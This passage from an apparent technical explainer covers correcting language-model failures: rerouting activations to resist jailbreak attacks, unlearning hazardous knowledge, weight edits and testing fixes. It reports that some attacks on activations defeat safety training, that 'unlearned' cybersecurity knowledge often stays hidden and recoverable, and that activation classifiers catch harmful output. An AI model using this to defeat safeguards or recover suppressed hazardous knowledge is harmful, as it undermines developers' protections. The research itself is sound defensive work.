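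Llama needed extra data because it already refused many harmful requests. If it had read each harmful answer after the request, its activations might have reflected refusing instead of complying. The researchers therefore included harmful answers without the requests, which lowered the average success rate of six kinds of attack from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to the ordinary text. Leaving the refusals out made the model more resistant to attacks but damaged its general ability.

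### What interpretability contributes

Interpretability guides the choice of target in this method. Zou and colleagues defined the goal in terms of the model's activations instead of its answers, and applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. Ordinary training by gradient descent then determined how to reach that goal, adjusting small matrices added to the weights throughout the first 21 of the model's 32 layers. The training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

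The vector h is the whole activation, including whatever it represents about grammar and topic. The researchers did not look for neurons, features or a direction that represent harm, so their method is much less local than a code patch, or even than removing the refusal direction. They consider earlier attempts to remove harmful circuits with mechanistic interpretability insufficient.

The rerouting loss also specifies only where the activation should not be. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a vast number of directions are perpendicular to h, and the loss is the same for all of them. The equivalent in code would be making a program crash whenever it enters a forbidden state. That is acceptable when the program should produce nothing, but it would not help with comparing 9.11 and 9.8, where the model needs to reach the right answer.

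In some cases, the retrained models begin a harmful answer and then switch to meaningless text, somewhat like a program crashing. When Zou and colleagues gave the retrained Llama the opening of a harmful answer, its activations at layer 5 stayed close to the original model's, but from layer 10 onward they pointed in very different directions. They often became much longer too, although neither training loss rewards this on harmful text. These unusual activations probably cause the meaningless text, as they may when steering is very strong. The researchers suggest that training could instead move harmful states toward a refusal, but they did not try it.

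### Effects on harmful output and general ability

Zou and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, both very old models now, on harmful requests from a standard benchmark. They used the requests unchanged and with nine kinds of attack. They had removed training examples worded much like the test requests and had not trained on the attacks. However, they had tuned the method's settings on other attack examples from the same benchmark.

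| Measure | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers without an attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Harmful answers when attackers alter the activations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Harmful answers, average of all ten conditions | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
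| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 65.4% | 65.4% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

The second row matters most given the refusal experiments, because its attack pushes activations along directions related to refusal. Under this attack, the original Llama answered nearly all the harmful requests, while the retrained model answered fewer than a tenth of them. The retrained model's protection therefore does not depend only on the refusal mechanism.

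Another version of Mistral, trained to resist one attack, still gave harmful answers 31.7% of the time on average, and its conversation score fell to 6.00. Rerouting therefore worked in more cases and had fewer side effects than this form of behavioral training.

However, scores on HellaSwag, which tests commonsense predictions about how a passage continues, fell by 2.2 points in Mistral and 1.8 in Llama. Small gains on other tests made up for the loss in Mistral's six-test average.

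For harmless requests, the researchers used 500 real messages that people had sent to GPT-4. The percentages in the table mean that refusals rose from 10 to 17 in Mistral and from 11 to 31 in Llama. This is a far better result than O'Brien and colleagues got by clamping Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature. Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% of the same 500 requests. But Llama still failed on an extra 4% of them. The researchers counted improbable text as well as stock refusal phrases, so some of these refusals may have been nonsense.

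Zou and colleagues also used the same data to train two small classifiers, without retraining the model. Each classifier read the activations at every token of an answer and replaced the answer with a refusal if it flagged any token as harmful. Its threshold was set so that it refused about as many harmless requests as the rerouted model did. Over five test conditions, the better classifier lowered Llama's rate of harmful answers from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. It lowered Mistral's rate from 80.6% to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for rerouting.

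This comparison favors the classifier somewhat, because the attackers did not know about it and so could not try to evade it. Even so, most of the benefit came from recognizing harmful states, which does not require changing them. A classifier also leaves the model's answers unchanged unless it intervenes, so its side effects are easier to check.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Rerouting developed from a method for unlearning, which means making a model lose particular knowledge. Li and colleagues introduced this method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), in 2024, together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that test for hazardous knowledge. RMU also uses two collections of text, one on the subject to forget and one on subjects to retain. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes how it moves every activation on the first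 collection toward the same vector, c·u, where u is a random unit vector and c sets the length. The two losses are

‖h' − c·u‖² on text to forget

‖h' − h‖² on text to retain

If u = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and c = 10, the target is (6, 0, 8). If the original activation was (3, 4, 0) and the new one is (4, −3, 0), the new activation has no rerouting loss, but its RMU loss is 4 + 9 + 64 = 77 because it is far from the target.

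A fixed target makes the choice of c important. Zou and colleagues say that c needs extensive tuning, and they could not get RMU's loss to work on Llama. On Mistral, RMU's loss reduced harmful answers to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for rerouting in the same test, but its conversation score was lower (7.1 compared with 7.5).

RMU looks fairly precise on its original task. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU can lower scores on WMDP's biology questions without greatly reducing MMLU scores. However, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that misdirecting a model's representations also produces side behaviors, which researchers can control.

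Another difficulty is that the two collections can share knowledge, as a security textbook and an ordinary programming course do. *DUSK* (2026) tests unlearning on documents that contain some facts found only in the text to forget and others that also appear elsewhere. Each of the nine methods tested either erased shared facts or failed to fully remove the facts it was meant to remove.

### Hidden knowledge

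A low score on hazardous questions could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model no longer uses it to answer. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) classify unlearning methods by which of these they aim for. The difference matters because knowledge that remains in the model might come back into use, just as a function left in a program could be called again after its menu item is deleted.

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a test that Deeb and Roger published in 2024. If a model has truly lost a set of unrelated facts, relearning some of them should not help it recall the rest. In their experiments, relearning some facts restored accuracy on the others to 88% of its original level.

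In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined the internals of publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures. When asked to choose a letter from A to D, some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. But 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

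The researchers found two main ways the knowledge was hidden. In some models, cybersecurity text acted like a backdoor trigger, setting off activity that disrupted the rest of the computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. In other models, the right answer seemed to form partway through the network and was then suppressed near the output. In several models, the suppression of some answers depended on only a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons.

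Deleting knowledge seems to require changing more neurons than that. Shone and Dunlap also tried to remove single facts from an ordinary model, and for 15 of 18 facts this took between 44 and 273 neurons. When they changed the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. If one fact can depend on over a hundred neurons, a few dozen are unlikely to hold everything a model knows about cybersecurity.

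But Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods in three model families and found that RMU and TAR held up well against prompt attacks, while ELM did not. The models' internal scores for the answers also closely matched the answers they gave, which suggests that the models were not concealing knowledge just by changing the format of their answers.

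These results are compatible. According to 凤凰网, TAR is one of the methods that suppress an answer near the output, so a model can resist testers' prompts and still contain the knowledge. Later adversarial testing found gaps in unlearning, and eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests.

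Multiple-choice scores can also exaggerate how much knowledge remains. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes models whose WMDP scores rose again after unlearning, but only 40–47% of the recovered answers appeared genuine, and the rest contained contradictory reasoning or broken text. Ranking the right answer first among four options is easier than explaining it, so the 14 models may have kept less usable knowledge than the count suggests.

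### The limits of a sample

Unlike the Python patch, rerouting and RMU come with no argument that they cover every case. Researchers define the failure by collecting examples of it, and the loss measures success only on those examples.

Suppose retraining moves the part of any activation that lies along (0.6, 0.8, 0) onto (0.8, −0.6, 0). The harmful activation (3, 4, 0) lies entirely along the first direction, so it becomes (4, −3, 0) and its rerouting loss is zero. A kind of harmful text missing from the training data might produce the activation (0, 1, 5), whose component along the first direction is only 0.8. This activation becomes (0.16, −0.12, 5), and its cosine with the original is still 0.98. The model would process this text almost as before, even though the training loss is zero.

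Zou and colleagues tested how far protection extends beyond the harmful text a model trains on by dividing that text into six categories and training a separate model on each. Llama resisted attacks best in the category it had trained on. Its protection in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training data, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities protected other categories better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. Mistral's protection depended less on the category.

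To protect a version of Llama that could send messages and use other software, the researchers added examples of harmful actions to the training data. When they forced the model to begin its reply with an action, it carried out 14% of 100 harmful requests, down from 82%, and its score on a test of ordinary software use rose slightly. But they focused on conversations with a single user message, so the results are weak evidence about harmful requests that develop over a long exchange.

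Side effects also depend on a sample, because the retain loss protects only the kinds of ordinary text that researchers included. Harmless requests that resemble the harmful examples are the hardest to protect. Adding more of them to the retained text should reduce false alarms, but it could also weaken the defense against harmful output, as adding refusals did in Llama.

Developers could also separate hazardous knowledge during pretraining. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a July 2026 method that confines such knowledge to particular modules, which developers can later switch off. This is closer to how programmers organize code, and it avoids having to find the knowledge after it has spread through the network. But someone still has to decide which training text belongs in which module, and knowledge from any hazardous text they miss could end up in the modules that stay on.

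## Making a correction permanent in the weights

Rerouting and unlearning change a model's weights, but most of the other interventions covered so far change its activations while it runs. Changing activations is like adding a wrapper in code. A programmer could leave the faulty Python function alone and write a second function that pads both decimals to the same length before calling it. The faulty function would then compare 9.11 with 9.80 and correctly choose 9.80. Anyone who called the faulty function directly would still get the wrong answer, just as anyone who runs a steered model without the steering software gets the original behavior. To make the correction part of the model, researchers have to change the weights.

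### When steering and a weight change are the same

For some kinds of steering this is easy. Suppose an MLP block multiplies its neurons' activations m by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, called a bias. Steering the block's output gives

(Wm + b) + a·v = Wm + (b + a·v)

so replacing b with b + a·v has exactly the same effect on every input.

Removing a direction can also become a weight change. Each column w of the matrix is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream, and the edit subtracts the column's component along v:

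w' = w − (v·w)v

If w = (3, 4, 0) and v = (1, 0, 0), then w' = (0, 4, 0). When the neuron's activation is 2, it now adds (0, 8, 0) instead of (6, 8, 0), the same result as removing v from its original output. Keeping the direction out of the residual stream entirely, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal, requires making this change to everything that writes to the stream, including the attention blocks and the table of token vectors.

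Conditional steering is not equivalent to adding a bias, because a bias applies to every token. Activation capping, for example, changes an activation only when it passes a threshold, and Meek and colleagues intervened only on tokens the model generated while reasoning.

Most weight changes, in turn, do more than a steering vector can. If D is the change to W, and μ is the average of m, the change adds

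Dm = Dμ + D(m − μ)

to the output. The first term is constant, so a steering vector can supply it, but the second varies from token to token. *First-Order Steering* (2026) treats steering as an approximation to a weight update in this spirit and derives bounds on the error. The varying part may be useful. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning a model once toward a behavior and once toward its opposite, then using the difference between the two weight changes to modify traits such as sycophancy. This often generalized further than steering activations did.

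When a steering vector can be written into the weights as an equivalent bias, moving it there makes it more convenient but no more precise. The bias corrects the same cases and has the same side effects as the vector, and it is harder to switch off for a particular request.

### Finding the rows to retrain

*RESCUE*, from September 2026, describes a method of searching for a small part of a model whose removal corrects errors, then retraining only that part. It applies the method to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small and well behind current models.

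The parts are rows of the matrices in the MLP blocks. In these models, two of a block's three matrices compute the neurons' activations, and each neuron has one row in each. The third matrix turns the activations into the block's output, with one row for each entry of the residual stream. Removing a row sets the number it computes to zero, which switches off a neuron if the row is in one of the first two matrices and stops the block from changing one entry of the stream if it is in the third.

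The researchers first collect questions the model gets wrong, and Gemini 3.1 Pro corrects each solution with as few changes as possible. In one solution, the model had taken $20 off a $200 leaf blower for a 20% discount. Gemini changed the $20 to $40, adjusted the total from $310 to $290, and changed nothing else.

Next, they freeze the weights and train a mask, which gives each row an adjustable number that determines whether the row stays. Training favors masks that make the corrected solutions more likely without making the model's existing correct solutions less likely, and it limits how many rows each matrix can lose.

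This first mask comes from fixed texts, but a model that writes its own solution can go wrong early and end up in situations those texts do not contain. The researchers therefore refine the mask by reinforcement learning. They sample four solutions to each question from the masked model, score the answers and the reasoning, and adjust the mask to make the better solutions more likely. They then restore removed rows in groups, starting with those the mask removed least decisively, as long as accuracy holds up.

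Removing the remaining rows already repairs some errors. In the last step, however, the researchers restore these rows and train them on the corrected solutions, keeping every other weight fixed. The result is an ordinary model that runs without extra software.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, after repairs based on a varied set of errors. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains small matrices added to the weights, and here it uses the same data.

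| Model | Original | Rows removed | LoRA | Rows retrained, first mask only | Rows retrained, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 84% | 88% | 87% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 76% | 50% | 73% | 77% |

The full method removed a net 55% of Qwen's errors, compared with 40% for LoRA. It removed only 15% of Llama's. LoRA lowered Llama's accuracy by 23 points, which suggests that the training settings did not suit that model, so the comparison on Qwen is fairer. The method's three-point accuracy lead over LoRA on Qwen comes from a single random seed.

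The repair is only loosely local. The mask for Qwen selected 1.49% of the eligible rows, but the model has about a million of these rows, with at least 4,096 weights each, so the last step trained more than 60 million weights.

### The same mistakes in new words

To test whether the method finds the cause of a recurring mistake, the researchers built five sets of 100 questions for each model, with each set sharing one type of error. Gemini wrote the questions by varying the names, numbers and setting of a question the model had failed. For each set, they found a separate group of rows, removed it and measured accuracy. They then reworded every question and tested the same removal again without further fitting.

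| Error type | Original wording, before → after | New wording, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: working back from a misleading premise | 2% → 93% | 28% → 42% |
| Qwen: tracking a changing state | 1% → 91% | 17% → 25% |
| Qwen: average without the lowest value | 4% → 94% | 3% → 16% |
| Qwen: adding up a declining group | 2% → 76% | 1% → 18% |
| Qwen: working back from a repeated increase | 0% → 91% | 0% → 23% |
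| Llama: gap to a cumulative target | 1% → 95% | 25% → 60% |
| Llama: converting a scale | 36% → 92% | 35% → 53% |
| Llama: risk as a percentage | 6% → 95% | 26% → 92% |
| Llama: unit price and total cost | 31% → 95% | 42% → 94% |
| Llama: fees and change | 24% → 94% | 15% → 75% |

Each score on the original wording covers all 100 questions, including the 80 the researchers used for fitting, so the fix may be less complete than the high scores suggest. A model that scored 93% must have got at least 13 of the other 20 right, but one that scored 76% could have missed all 20.

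Qwen's accuracy averaged 25% on the reworded questions, compared with 89% on the originals. This is a poor result for an easy test, because the new versions kept the same names, numbers and answers. A code patch that worked only for certain phrasings would not count as a fix. Llama did much better, averaging 75%, so its rows probably are related to the type of problem, but it still got almost half the reworded scale conversions wrong.

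When the researchers repeated the whole search on reworded questions, for two error types in each model, accuracy rose to 94–96%. The method can find rows that work for either wording, but a company would need to know which wordings to include in the search. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for a different method, in which one language model edits another's weights. The edits carried over only to wordings that the editing model had been told to expect in a test.

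The gap between collected errors and new ones is even clearer on medical questions. After retraining, Qwen answered 78.5% of its collected errors correctly, up from 3%, and Llama answered 81%, up from zero. Yet on the public benchmark from the same source, Qwen's accuracy rose only from 59% to 60%, and Llama's stayed at 59%. If the repairs had corrected new errors at the same rate and broken nothing, both scores would have passed 90%. By contrast, Qwen's repair for the varied mathematics errors corrected about half of the collected errors and reduced benchmark errors by a similar share.

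### Random rows, other abilities and later repairs

When the researchers remove rows, it matters which ones they choose. For two error types in each model, they ran the same optimization starting from ten random masks, each with as many rows in each matrix as the method's own masks. Average accuracy after removal ranged from 0% to 13.5%, and the best random mask reached 30%, while the method's own masks reached 90–95%.

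But the researchers did not train the random rows, so this control does not test the final repair. Removing a random row is unlikely to correct anything, but training can make a row useful whatever it did before. Retraining a random 1.5% of the rows might therefore have worked nearly as well. The LoRA comparison does not rule this out, because LoRA changes the weights in a different way.

Side effects were mostly small. Across 20 repairs, the repaired models kept an average of 99.4% of their original scores on eight other benchmarks. Some losses were larger. After the varied mathematics repair, Llama's score on a test of multi-step arithmetic fell from 73% to 68%, and after the medical repair, its average over the eight benchmarks fell from 62.4% to 59.8%.

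A company would also find errors one after another, so the researchers repaired the five types in sequence, starting each time from the previously repaired model. Accuracy over the five sets rose from 1.8% to 90.8% in Qwen and from 19.6% to 92.6% in Llama. Later repairs undid little of the earlier ones, with a largest loss of eight points. This is encouraging, although these scores again include questions used for fitting. The accumulated changes lowered Llama's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 48% to 42%, but left Qwen's unchanged.

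### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

Researchers can also change a model's weights without training it. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small reasoning model, by editing its weights without using gradients. Qwen often repeated the same few lines of reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Astra could inspect and change the weights in Python and run the model on up to 50 batches of text.

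Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit step by step. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one productive and one looping in each pair. Subtracting averages, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal, gave a direction u that points toward looping. Astra then changed columns of the MLP output matrices in two layers:

w' = w − α(u·w)u

With α = 1, this removes the direction, as in the earlier example. With α = 6, a column that added 1 unit along u now adds −5 units, so it pushes against looping. Astra tried several versions on practice problems.

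| Edit | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, random direction | 12.5% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The final edit changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the model. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that reached the token limit fell from 93% to 33%. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that scores on an instruction-following test also rose, from 21.0% to 62.3%. The fix therefore also helped on a task unlike the practice problems, probably because the model had been looping there too.

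Takehi and colleagues presented this as a language model natively reading and writing weights. ZhiW and three colleagues at UC San Diego showed that the edit is equivalent to steering along u, with a strength that depends linearly on how active the edited columns' neurons are. They also improved the edit by training the vector that sets this strength. They think Astra's most useful choice was to compute u from short texts written for the purpose, which worked substantially better than using Qwen's own output.

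The reanalysis makes the method somewhat less novel but doesn't reduce its practical effect. Agarwal and colleagues used the same formula on sign errors, but their direction only distinguished plus from minus. Astra's direction distinguishes looping from productive reasoning, so pushing against it opposes the failure itself. This kind of intervention can fix a behavior when the direction represents the mistake, but it can only control which answer the model gives when the direction represents one of the possible answers.

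It also helped that Qwen already had the ability that the failure was blocking. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that Astra could not do the same for Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Gemma's accuracy rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The paper also notes that each budget had only one run, and that an attempt with 25 batches reached just 14.1% on MATH-500. A repeat with the full budget might have turned out differently.

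Barry replaced most of Astra's search with a linear program, which looks for the smallest change that pushes looping tokens away from u while barely affecting productive ones. With Astra's direction, the program matched the accuracy of Astra's edit on two mathematics benchmarks while changing an eighth as many weights. A direction computed from Qwen's own output with a simple repetition detector did almost as well on MATH-500, scoring 47.8% compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. The linear program took a few minutes, while Astra had spent about eight hours choosing the columns and strengths.

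### A smaller edit and a hidden bias

In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) tested whether ordinary training could find an equally small edit. Syed collected correct solutions that Qwen had written with its reasoning mode off, rewrote them in the reasoning format, and trained only the weights with the largest gradients. Changing 140 weights raised MATH-500 accuracy from 15.4% to 39.0%, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer.

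The location of the weights mattered for small edits but made little difference for larger ones. With 1,398 weights, Syed got 42.9% by choosing those with the largest gradients and 16.3% by choosing at random. With 139,750 weights, the figures were 45.5% and 43.4%. So an edit the size of Astra's can be made almost anywhere in the model and still reduce looping, at least if gradient descent sets the values. This strengthens the doubt about the retrained rows in *RESCUE*, which contain hundreds of times as many weights.

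Many of the weights with the largest gradients were in columns that multiply a nearly constant activation, and training mostly changed columns of this kind. Qwen's linear layers have no biases, so training could not add a constant vector directly, but changing these columns acts much like adding a bias. One of the activations has an average of −2.69 and a standard deviation of only 0.07, so adding (0.1, 0, 0) to its column adds about (−0.27, 0, 0) to the output at every token.

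Syed tested this by training only four such columns, then calculating the constant vectors they should add in the first three layers. On 96 problems, adding these vectors to the unedited model gave 45.8% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for the model with edited columns and 11.5% for the original. The steered model finished its reasoning on 57 problems and the edited model on 69, so the match was close but not exact.

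Turning off the reasoning mode is a simpler remedy for looping. The unedited Qwen then scores 41.0% on MATH-500, about the same as Syed's edits with reasoning on. Astra's edit scored 52.1% in Syed's test when answers could run to 32,768 tokens, but it used about 22,000 tokens per answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and otherwise the same settings, it scored only 6.7%.

The two edits also interact. Adding Syed's larger edit at full strength to Astra's gave 49.7%, no better than Astra's alone, because the model then stopped reasoning too early. At half strength, the combination reached 62.2%, higher than either edit alone. Two permanent corrections can therefore work better together than separately, but someone has to tune the combination.

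### Repairing damage that researchers planted

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) report the closest a model has come to debugging another network like a program. They overwrote eight neighboring rows of one MLP output matrix in a copy of Qwen3.5-27B with random noise, and the damaged copy solved almost none of its test problems. They then told an undamaged Qwen3.5-27B only that some of the copy's weights were corrupted. It could inspect and edit the copy's weights in Python and run the copy up to 20 times, but it could not use gradients or see the original weights.

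Qwen found the damaged matrix and wrote new values into the corrupted rows. Accuracy on new text problems rose from 0% to 33%. The undamaged model scored about 57% on other problems from the same collection, so the repair was incomplete. But it was broader than any repair of a learned error described so far. Although Qwen had worked only with text, the repaired copy regained 83% of the original accuracy on six image benchmarks. On one of these, which tests clicking the right place on a screen, it scored 89%, compared with 93% for the undamaged model.

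Planted damage of this sort is much easier to repair than a learned failure. It has one cause in one place, whereas a wrong sign's lead in Phi-4 came from about fifteen layers. The noise was also 200 times as large as the matrix's usual values, so a simple scan of row lengths would find the damaged rows, which were roughly 200 times as long as their neighbors. The weights behind a learned mistake look like any others, because the same training produced them all.

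The damaged rows also did nothing useful that a repair might break. Even setting them to zero would have removed the noise, though it would also have removed the block's contribution to eight entries of the residual stream. A neuron involved in a learned error usually contributes to other behaviors as well. Finally, the goal was clear because the damaged copy had once worked, whereas a model that has never compared decimals reliably has no earlier working state to restore.

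Fan and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-27B edit its own undamaged weights, which is a better test of whether editing can fix learned failures. Qwen saw how each edit performed on a reserved set of practice problems before submitting it. It submitted nothing in five of the first eight sessions. Two of the three edits it did submit made it significantly more accurate, and the better one raised its score on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. As with Astra's edit, fewer answers then ran out of tokens. In one example, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times.

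The smaller models in the same family did worse. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model submitted an edit to its own weights that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

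## Testing a fix for side effects and missed cases

The smaller Qwen model's edit to itself did obvious damage, but most bad fixes are harder to spot. An intervention can correct every case its developers try and still miss the same failure when the wording changes, or break answers that nobody checked.

### A test in six steps

Suppose a company has changed a few neurons so that its model stops ranking 9.11 above 9.8. It could test the change as follows.

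1. Write down the failure and the pass mark before running any tests. The company might require 99% accuracy on new pairs of positive decimals and let at most 0.5% of previously correct answers change. This stops it from later picking whichever measure makes the fix look best.
2. Test new cases, reworded cases and near misses. New pairs catch a fix that fits only the examples used to build it. Rewording catches one that depends on the phrasing, as *RESCUE*'s repairs of Qwen mostly did. Near misses look like the failure but need the original answer, such as software versions 9.8 and 9.11, and they catch a fix that applies too widely.
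3. Make the same change on cases the model already got right. This catches an intervention that only switches the answer, as subtracting the sign direction did in Llama.
4. Change an equal number of random components that are about as active as the chosen ones. If this helps just as much, the company has not found the cause of the failure.
5. Vary the strength, including zero. This catches a fix that works at only one setting, or that does no better than leaving the model alone.
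6. Run tests of unrelated abilities and of safety. The other steps use inputs close to the failure, so they would miss damage like the loss of mathematical ability when O'Brien and colleagues strengthened a refusal feature.

If the company adjusts the fix after seeing the results, it needs fresh cases for the next round.

In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) followed several of these steps when studying which attention heads Qwen2.5-7B uses to copy earlier text. Each prompt listed pairs such as "A red, B blue, C green" and then repeated one of the letters. The plan required the unmodified model to prefer the right color at least 95% of the time. It did so only 93% of the time, so Erramilli stopped before looking at any interventions. The next study kept strict requirements but fixed in advance which prompts would count, so its results apply only to prompts the model already handled well.

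For each of the eight heads in the study, Erramilli picked a control head from the same layer, matched partly on the size of its output. Replacing the eight heads' outputs with averages lowered the right answer's lead by 3.45 logits, compared with 0.17 for the controls.

Holding back the test results also helped in a related study of GPT-2. An audit found that the scoring had accidentally allowed a different intervention to be chosen for each prompt with knowledge of the outcome. Erramilli corrected this before looking at the validation and test results.

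### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a fix passes every trial. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were any higher than this, the trials would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

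| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The same limit applies to side effects. Subtracting the sign direction broke none of Qwen's 50 correct signs on integration problems, but the true rate of breakage could still have been almost 6%. One failure in n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so a tester who dismisses it as a fluke understates the limit by more than a third.

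Repeats of one prompt are not independent trials, so Sandoval's 1,000 identical runs count as one trial. With one trial, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate, whereas 1,000 independent trials would give 0.3%. When the software picks tokens at random, repeats measure how often the fix fails on that prompt, but they provide no information about other prompts.

Prompts built from the same template can cause a milder version of this problem. If a fix works on either all or none of a template's prompts, 300 prompts from ten templates provide only as much evidence as ten independent trials, and the limit is 26%. In one GPT-2 test, Erramilli accounted for such overlap by treating 512 prompts as 32 groups, each with its own pair of names, when estimating uncertainty.

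The trials must also resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. Even then, the limit doesn't apply to deliberate attacks. If a fix fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts, someone who tries 3,000 of them at random should expect about three failures, and a skilled attacker will find failures at a higher rate.

### Success through a dormant pathway

An intervention can produce the right answer without acting on the part of the model that normally produces it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y, using three hidden numbers:

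h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The number h₁ also contains the input but has no effect on the output. The number h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is zero for every input.

We now run the network on 5 and copy part of its activation into a run on 1. Copying h₃ changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), so the output becomes 5, as expected. Copying along the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), halfway between h₁ and h₂, also gives 5. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5. The patch switches on h₂ using the difference in h₁, although the network normally uses neither.

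This patch would pass a test that checked only outputs, but it works only while h₁ contains a copy of the input. Because h₁ doesn't affect the output, nothing in training would keep that copy accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. In their task, the model completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying the value along it from one run to another changes the answer as intended. The table shows the percentage of the right name's lead that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

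| Copied part | Lead removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activations cannot affect its output. When the researchers removed the part of the trained direction that lay in those dimensions, most of its effect vanished. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same kind of check, which suggests the model uses it.

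Dormant pathways may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not found them. Makelov and colleagues show that editing one weight matrix can work by activating such a pathway, even if that matrix doesn't store the fact.

### The reply and later evidence

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these effects illusions, because they see them as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They also point out that the check for a disconnected part can reject a direction that the network uses. In the tiny network, only the (0, 0.4, 0.2) part of the h₃ direction can affect the output, and patching along that part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5.

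That calculation uses the part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one gives 5, but the same procedure also gives 5 for the misleading direction v. The check therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. This supports the objection, although it doesn't explain why the two trained directions in GPT-2 behaved so differently.

Wu and colleagues also argue that switching 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had defended using the lead, arguing that several components with moderate effects could together switch an answer. The reply's most useful criticism for anyone testing a fix is that a separate experiment on facts trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A trained direction, like a trained model, needs to be tested on examples that weren't used to train it.

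*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports misleading directions in a more realistic setting, Llama-3.1-8B doing two-digit addition. The researchers looked for the part of the model that carries the one. For 27 + 64, copying in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They trained an intervention that produced such changes by editing two dimensions of the activations. But removing both dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%.

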